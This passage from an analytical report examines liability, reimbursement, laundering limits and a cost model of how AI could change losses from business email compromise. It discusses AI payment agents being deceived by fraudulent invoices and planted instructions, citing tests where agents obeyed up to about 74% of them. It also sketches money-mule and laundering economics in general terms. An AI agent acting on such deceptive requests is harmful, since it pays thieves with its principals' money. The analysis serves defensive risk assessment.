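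Hegira lost its case against Fifth Third Bank in July 2026 because it didn't identify an agreed procedure that the bank had failed to follow, ABA Banking Journal reports. Hegira argued that the bank's fraud scoring and alerts should have caught the transfers, which went to recipients who shared an address in Miami. The judge held that such measures count only if the bank and customer have agreed to use them as security procedures. A firm that wants its bank to call before paying a new account should have that written into the contract.

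The bank that receives the money has limited duties too. Studco, a building supplies company, redirected payments to a criminal's account at a Virginia credit union after receiving an email that seemed to come from a supplier. The name on the account didn't match the supplier's. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that the credit union wasn't liable because it lacked "actual knowledge" of the mismatch, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Holds UCC Article 4A Requires Beneficiary Bank's Actual Knowledge* (2025). The Supreme Court left the ruling in place that October when it declined to hear Studco's appeal, CU Times (2025) reported.

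### What no court has decided

A separate body of American law deals with contracts made by software. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers any program that acts without a person's review. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts Legislature, *Automated transactions; contracts*), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware" of what they did.

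So if a criminal tricked a firm's agent into ordering goods from an honest seller, the seller might be able to enforce the order. The Act lets individuals back out of some transactions if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, but a company can't count on that protection. The Act also does little to settle who must replace money paid to a thief on a false invoice, because the contract itself isn't in dispute. Hallam & Reed still owes Norrvik for the timber.

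The firm might try to recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers such disputes unresolved and expects them to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025) noted that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when a criminal deceives an AI agent into sending or approving a business payment.

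According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, the law firm Gamma Law expects courts to rely on "functional attribution", which would generally treat a transaction delegated to an agent as the user's own. Suppliers also write contracts that make the user responsible, though Future of Privacy Forum points out that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that shifts all responsibility to the user.

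### British reimbursement and insurance

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of authorised payment scams, up to £85,000 a claim. The rule covers only payments made within the UK by individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a larger company that pays a false invoice cannot claim under it.

UK Finance's figures for 2025 show the difference. Individuals lost £13.3 million to invoice scams and got back £9.4 million, or 71%. Businesses lost £28.0 million and got back £10.6 million, or 38%. Businesses also lost £4.8 million to CEO fraud and got back about 23%. The business figures include very small firms that the rule protects, so larger firms may have recovered a smaller share.

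Insurance may cover some of the rest. Coalition's funds transfer claims show that insurers cover this kind of loss, but policies often set a lower limit for social engineering than for other thefts, and some pay only if the firm made a call-back. If a policy covers transfers by a deceived employee, the insurer could argue that it doesn't apply when the criminal deceived only software. A firm should settle that with its insurer before letting an agent make payments.

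### Who invests in checks

Making a firm refund a fraud victim gives it a reason to prevent the next theft, even though the refund doesn't reduce what the thief keeps. The best evidence comes from Britain, where a reimbursement rule splits the cost equally between the firm that sends the money and the firm that receives it. Receiving firms therefore had to start paying for fraud committed by their own customers.

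Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of the scams it studied was 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. One firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included payment holds and monitoring of incoming money. Across the market, firms' annual costs for prevention, claims and reporting rose by £44 million to £56 million.

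The evidence isn't conclusive. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that increase were fraud displaced by the rule, it would offset more than half of the gain. The regulator responsible for the policy also commissioned the evaluation.

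UK Finance replied that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud" and pointed to a 19% rise in reported losses in 2025. Much of the disagreement arises because UK Finance counts scams when banks close the case, while Frontier Economics counts them when the payment happens. The interviews and the pattern across firms still make it likely that liability led firms to invest more in checks.

Under American law, the loss usually falls on whoever was best placed to prevent the fraud, according to ALFA International's *Small World, Big Schemes* (2026). The Studco case fits that description only partly, because Studco could have called its supplier, but the credit union was better placed to compare the supplier's name with the account holder's. Since a receiving bank's liability depends on actual knowledge of a mismatch, the bank has little legal reason to look for one, and looking could even make it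 liable.

The customer's own bank has a reason to offer good security, because an agreed procedure moves the loss to the customer. Under New York's text, a customer who refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in a record to be bound by it generally bears the loss from orders that pass it. A firm that gives up dual approval so that its agent can pay bills overnight may be accepting that risk.

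Companies that supply agents have the least settled incentives, because it is unclear whether they will ever have to pay for losses. Goodwin expects large merchants to use contracts to shift the risk of disputed purchases to these companies, while smaller merchants may lack the leverage to do so. Large and small firms that buy agents to handle their invoices probably differ in the same way.

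## How much agents change the attacker's return

AI can raise a criminal's income from email fraud by making messages cheaper to write and by speeding up work inside a hijacked mailbox. It can also raise or lower that income when agents take over payment decisions from clerks. The return formula roughly estimates each effect, but some inputs are little better than guesses, so each is labelled below as measured, inferred or assumed. Measured inputs were counted or priced, if only in a test. Inferred inputs come from measurements of something related, and assumed inputs have no data behind them.

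### What cheaper writing is worth

The ServiceNow campaign asked for nearly $50,000 (measured). Suppose the criminal keeps half of any payment (assumed). The banks' freezes suggest a share of about 80% before laundering fees, so half leaves a generous amount for launderers. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost of generating a personalised message at up to $0.004 (measured). One payment then covers this many messages:

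($50,000 × 0.5) ÷ $0.004 = 6,250,000

An attacker recovers the cost of writing the messages if one in 6.25 million leads to a payment. The same calculation works for more expensive ways of writing them.

| Way of writing | Cost per message | One payment covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI, text only | $0.004 (measured) | 6,250,000 messages |
| AI, with research on each person | $0.03 (measured) | 830,000 |
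| A person for seven minutes, Russian wage | $0.64 (inferred) | 39,000 |
| A person for seven minutes, American wage | $4 (inferred) | 6,250 |

The large saving came from replacing human writers with AI, which criminals have been doing for several years, and further savings on writing matter little. Assuming one message in 10,000 leads to a payment, the average message brings in $2.50. An attacker who paid a writer the American wage would lose $1.50 per message, while one using AI at three cents per message would make $2.47. Cutting the three cents to $0.004 adds only 1% to the profit, or about 5% if one message in 50,000 leads to a payment.

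The calculation leaves out the cost of finding the right people to write to, getting the mail delivered, answering the clerk's questions and supplying a bank account. If we assume those costs come to $1 an attempt, a criminal would need one payment in 25,000 messages to break even, and eliminating the cost of writing the messages would lower the total cost by 0.4%.

Competition can also use up the savings. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes online theft as a business that anyone can enter. New thieves keep joining while it is profitable, which lowers the average income. The total available also shrinks, because constant fraudulent mail makes people more suspicious and gives banks a reason to spend more on detection. Lower writing costs make entry easier still, so a drop in every criminal's takings will offset some of the savings.

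### Faster work in hijacked mailboxes

A criminal gang that spends fewer hours on each mailbox can work through more mailboxes. Its monthly takings, before laundering fees, are

takings = (H ÷ t) × s × A, up to a limit of M

where H is the gang's working hours in a month, t is the hours each mailbox takes, s is the share of mailboxes that yield a theft and A is the average theft. M is the most that the gang can launder in a month.

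Only A has been measured, at about $120,000. The example assumes a gang that works 800 hours a month, steals from one mailbox in ten and can launder $600,000.

| Hours per mailbox | Mailboxes a month | Thefts | Takings without a limit | Takings with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| 16 | 50 | 5 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 | $960,000 | $600,000 |

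Halving the hours a gang spends on each mailbox doubles its takings, until the time per mailbox falls to 16 hours. Below that, the gang can divert more money than it can launder, so a faster assistant does not increase its takings.

Even an assistant that read everything instantly would leave the gang with other work. If we assume that 30 of the original 40 hours go on reading and the other 10 on getting into the mailbox, writing to the victim and answering questions, the assistant would at most quadruple takings. The gang also needs a supply of mailboxes. Supply was no obstacle in 2011, when Florêncio and Herley cited a single network of infected computers that held 489,000 email passwords. More accounts now require a second proof of identity, so a stolen password may be worth less.

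No public source reports how many hours criminals spend on a hijacked mailbox, with or without AI. PYMNTS's *FBI Warns AI Hackers Need Three Hours. Can Companies Stop Them?* (2026) covers an FBI warning about how quickly attackers can gain privileged access to a corporate network, which is a different task from finding an invoice worth exploiting.

### The argument that laundering is the bottleneck

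Florêncio and Herley infer that sending money irreversibly and untraceably must be hard, because American banks refund consumers for nearly all unauthorised transfers. If it were easy, any customer could move her savings to a second account of her own, claim that a thief had done it and collect a refund, and banks couldn't afford to offer refunds.

A thief needs a mule to accept a transfer that the bank can reverse and forward the money by a method that it can't. For example, if a thief moves $9,000 from a victim to a mule, the mule might keep $900 and forward $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who has then lost the $8,100 that the thief gained.

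Mules were scarcer than stolen passwords. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to one, and the journalist Brian Krebs's finding that most mules handled a single transfer of just under $10,000. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), they concluded that a small fall in the number of hijacked accounts would not reduce fraud. The same reasoning implies that hijacking accounts faster wouldn't increase fraud.

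They also pointed out that thieves offered stolen credentials for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that emptying an account is worth far more than getting into it. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, nobody had observed a completed sale.

The argument fits payment diversion less well than password theft, because the bank usually owes the firm no refund. Krebs made a related objection at the time, that the main victims were small and mid-size businesses, which were liable for their losses (reported in jabenninghoff, 2012, *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*).

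Florêncio and Herley had limited their claim to American consumers. For small businesses, they multiplied 1.25 million firms by a 1% chance of a successful attack and a $10,000 theft, which comes to $125 million a year. Reported BEC losses in 2025 were 24 times that. The two figures cover different crimes, but the comparison suggests that BEC criminals don't depend on mules who can each move $10,000. At $10,000 each, the 2025 losses would have taken about 300,000 mule transfers, whereas the Norfund thieves received $10 million in a single account.

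BEC criminals need accounts that can take a large payment without alarming the bank, and there are signs that such accounts are also hard to replace. In March 2025, the FBI had banks freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The account's owner was another fraud victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank knew about the earlier freeze and raised the alarm, so the city's bank was able to recall the money. Criminals with plenty of good accounts probably wouldn't have directed $6 million to one that a bank had already frozen, though they may not have known about the freeze.

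A European BEC group with at least 113 victims recruited hundreds of mules, according to a notice on AMLP Forum. That is several mules for each victim, so moving the money took a lot of work even for a successful group.

### Cryptocurrency and instant payments

Cryptocurrency gives criminals an irreversible way to send money abroad, which Florêncio and Herley thought only a mule could provide. But few BEC victims pay in it directly. The FBI counted 1,526 BEC complaints with a cryptocurrency connection in 2025, with losses of $84 million, or 3% of the BEC total. A clerk who pays suppliers by bank transfer would find a request for bitcoin odd. The money still usually goes to a bank account first, and cryptocurrency helps criminals only with moving it from there.

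Capacity for those later steps has grown. Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm, estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. Chinese-language networks handled about a fifth of the 2025 total. They advertise on the messaging service Telegram and use marketplaces that hold the money until both sides have done their part. These marketplaces partly solve a problem that Florêncio and Herley described in 2011, when they argued that crime could not become a mature business because criminals had no way to enforce a contract.

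Chainalysis declined to explain its method to Reuters, according to Insurance Journal, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Part of the growth also comes from cryptocurrency crime itself, since money that victims paid in cryptocurrency needs no bank account. But even if the estimate is far too high, a laundering business that has grown several times over in five years doesn't have a fixed capacity. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, describes professional launderers who still use networks of mules alongside cryptocurrency to handle money from scams.

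Instant payments shorten the time a bank has to react. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, analysed £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. Of the money that came in, 28% left within 15 minutes and another 25% within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. Britain's instant payment system carried 57% of the outgoing payments, and most of the rest left through debit cards, cash withdrawals and other transfers. The data come from one bank and cover scams of all kinds, many of them much smaller than a typical BEC theft.

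Deutsche Bank notes that banks throughout the euro area must now send and receive instant payments too. This probably raises k, the share the criminal keeps, and lets a gang move more money through each account before a bank closes it, but the gang still has to obtain the accounts. About 60% of the mule accounts at Lloyds were more than a year old, so criminals seem to have relied largely on established customers, whom they have to recruit or deceive one at a time.

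Laundering capacity is therefore best treated as a limit that rises slowly and costs money to raise. When gangs can steal faster than launderers can work, they have to compete for launderers, which drives up fees, so part of the gain from a faster assistant goes to the launderers.

Estimating a range for total losses requires two more assumptions. The first is that 40% of BEC losses begin with a hijacked mailbox. The second is that an assistant doesn't raise those losses if laundering capacity is fixed and fully used, raises them by 50% if capacity grows a little, and raises them by 150% if gangs have as much room to expand as the one in the example. Total BEC losses would then rise by 0%, 20% or 60%.

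### How many payments agents handle

The third effect depends on how many payments pass through agents that can act on them, and no survey measures this. The available surveys count firms instead, and most cover AI in general rather than agents.

| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ardent Partners, August 2026 | 194 finance and payables leaders | 23% use AI across several payables functions, 34% are piloting it |
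| IFOL, June 2026 | Organisations worldwide | 19% use AI in accounts payable, 77% still enter invoices by hand |
| Crisil Coalition Greenwich, February 2026 | More than 100 firms | Under 10% of treasury teams use AI for core functions |
| PYMNTS, July 2025 | 60 finance chiefs at large American companies | 12% use or are piloting agents |

Ardent Partners' *The State of AP 2026 Pt. 5* (2026), sponsored by two companies that sell payables software, reports the highest figures. IFOL (2026), a professional body for finance staff, worked with the software company SAP Concur. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Treasuries Are Slow to Adopt AI, Survey Finds* (2026), which covers the Crisil survey, attributes slow adoption to a lack of expertise and messy data.

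Another survey found that a third of finance leaders had fully integrated agents, according to WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026). But those agents do planning and analysis, so they can't pay a false invoice.

Letting AI make payments is also a much bigger step than using it. The 12% in PYMNTS's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025) amounts to seven companies. Three would let an agent carry out tasks with human approval, and none would give it substantial or full autonomy. That survey is more than a year old, and firms' use of agents has advanced since. Treasury News Network lists paying pre-approved invoices among the early uses of agents in treasury departments. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* reports that many organisations already let AI read and record invoices without human help, but that real autonomy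 is much rarer than the marketing suggests.

According to IFOL, 19% of organisations use AI in accounts payable, and 49% of those use it to match or approve invoices, which is about 9% of all organisations. Assuming agents decide half of the payments at those firms, they handle roughly 5% of payments overall. The true share could easily be 1%, because much of what firms call AI only reads invoices and a person still decides. It could also be higher by value if large firms adopt agents sooner. A share of 20% within a few years is plausible, given how many firms are running pilots.

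### Low, middle and high cases

Let a be the share of payments that agents handle. The existing process pays a false request with probability p_h. An unchecked agent pays it with probability p_a, and an independent check stops the agent's payment with probability v. The overall chance of payment is

p′ = (1 − a)p_h + a p_a(1 − v)

The first part covers payments that still go through the old process. The second covers payments handled by agents, where fraud succeeds only if the agent accepts the fraudulent request as genuine and the check fails to catch it.

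All three cases assume that p_h is 2%, the same as for the clerk at Hallam & Reed who receives a stranger's invoice. The values of p_a are inferred from tests in which agents obeyed between 0% and about 74% of dishonest requests or planted instructions. Hardly any of those tests involved payments. The values of v are assumed.

| Case | p_a | v | Agent pays despite the check | Change in losses if a is 5% | Change in losses if a is 20% |
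|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | −4% | −15% |
| Middle | 20% | 80% | 4% | +5% | +20% |
| High | 50% | 50% | 25% | +58% | +230% |

In the low case, agents reduce losses because a fairly careful agent and a dependable phone call together let through fewer false requests than the old process. This case is plausible because the best agents in AgentPhishing complied with none of the deceptive emails, and nearly all finance staff in AFP's survey said their organisation already makes call-backs.

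The high case describes a firm that buys a cheap agent and lets half of its checks lapse. Its losses come as much from the missing checks as from the agent. Suppose clerks believe 20% of false requests and a call-back catches 90% of those, which gives the assumed p_h of 2%. An agent that accepted the same share, with the same call-back, would also pay 2% of false requests, so losses wouldn't change. They would rise if the firm dropped the call-back to save time.

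To keep losses from rising, v must be at least 1 − p_h/p_a, where v is the share of the agent's mistakes that a check stops, and p_h and p_a are the shares of false requests that the old process and the agent accept. If the old process accepts 2%, an agent that accepts 20% needs a check that stops 90% of its mistakes, and an agent that accepts 50% needs one that stops 96%. An agent that accepts only 2% matches the old process without a check.

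These results depend heavily on p_h, which nobody has measured. A mediocre agent increases losses most at a firm that is already hard to defraud. If the old process pays only one false request in 500, agents handling 5% of payments in the middle case nearly double losses instead of raising them by 5%. If it pays one in 20, the same agents reduce losses by 1%.

The value of a might also be too low, because it is the share of all payments that agents handle, and criminals can choose where to send false requests. If they wrote to firms with payment agents four times as often as to other firms, agents would receive about 17% of the false requests while handling only 5% of payments, and the last column of the table would already apply.

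The formula assumes that the number of attempts and the size of each theft are fixed. But a higher success rate would attract more attempts, and a cap on what an agent may pay would make each theft smaller.

### Adding the three effects

Each attempt costs the attacker very little compared with what a successful theft brings in, so profit changes by nearly the same proportion as takings. We can therefore estimate the change in profit by multiplying the three effects, using agents' current share of payments, roughly 5%.

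| Change in the attacker's return | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper writing | 0% | +1% | +5% |
| Faster work in hijacked mailboxes | 0% | +20% | +60% |
| Agents that act on payments | −4% | +5% | +58% |
| All three | −4% | +27% | +165% |

If victims' losses changed in the same proportion, the $3.05 billion reported to the FBI for 2025 would become about $2.9 billion in the low case, $3.9 billion in the middle case and $8.1 billion in the high case. These are not forecasts for a particular year, and losses could fall outside this range. The high case also requires launderers to handle nearly three times as much BEC money. That looks possible given the growth in cryptocurrency laundering, but they would still need bank accounts to receive the money.

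Multiplying the effects treats them as independent, which isn't quite right. A thief who reads a supplier's mailbox quickly can send a better false invoice, which an agent is then more likely to accept. But a careful payment agent protects a firm against fast thieves as well as slow ones.

### Will losses rise sharply?

Some people reasonably argue that losses must climb steeply. AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, so there will be more of them. Firms are giving agents control over payments, agents are easy to fool, and criminals can launder whatever they steal.

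There is good evidence for the speed. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarizes research published around the Black Hat conference in August. Some intruders moved from the first computer they compromised to another in less than 30 minutes. But phishing, stolen credentials and badly configured systems remained the central risks. The findings cover attacks on computer networks in general, and none is specific to BEC.

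Because the attacks are familiar, calling a supplier's known number works just as well against payment diversion whether the thief spent an afternoon or five months on the attack.

More attacks may not produce proportionally more thefts. The share of American organisations that experienced attempted or successful BEC rose significantly in 2025, to 74%, according to the Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026). Reported losses have grown slowly since chatbots appeared, so if attempts have multiplied, most of the additional ones have failed.

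The FBI's AI label is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because victims rarely know whether AI wrote a message. The label covers 1% of BEC losses. Even if the true share were ten times that, AI would have played some part in about $300 million of losses, and many of those thefts would have happened without it.

Few firms had agents that act on payments in 2025, so this history provides little evidence about them. The small AI share does not show that they are safe.

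Firms are moving toward handing payments to agents, but they have not yet done so on a large scale. Whether agents are easier to fool than the existing process depends on which agent a firm buys and which checks it keeps. The premise about laundering is stronger than it was in 2011, though adding laundering capacity still costs money and takes time.

The formula gives the share of false requests that payment agents would have to pay, after every check, to double losses on their own. If agents handle 5% of payments and the old process pays one false request in fifty, that share is 42%. If they handle 20% of payments, it falls to 12%. If the old process pays only one false request in 500, agents handling 5% of payments could double losses by paying about 4%. On present evidence a moderate rise in losses is more likely than a sharp one, but that could change quickly if firms expand what their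 agents may pay before measuring how often false requests get through.
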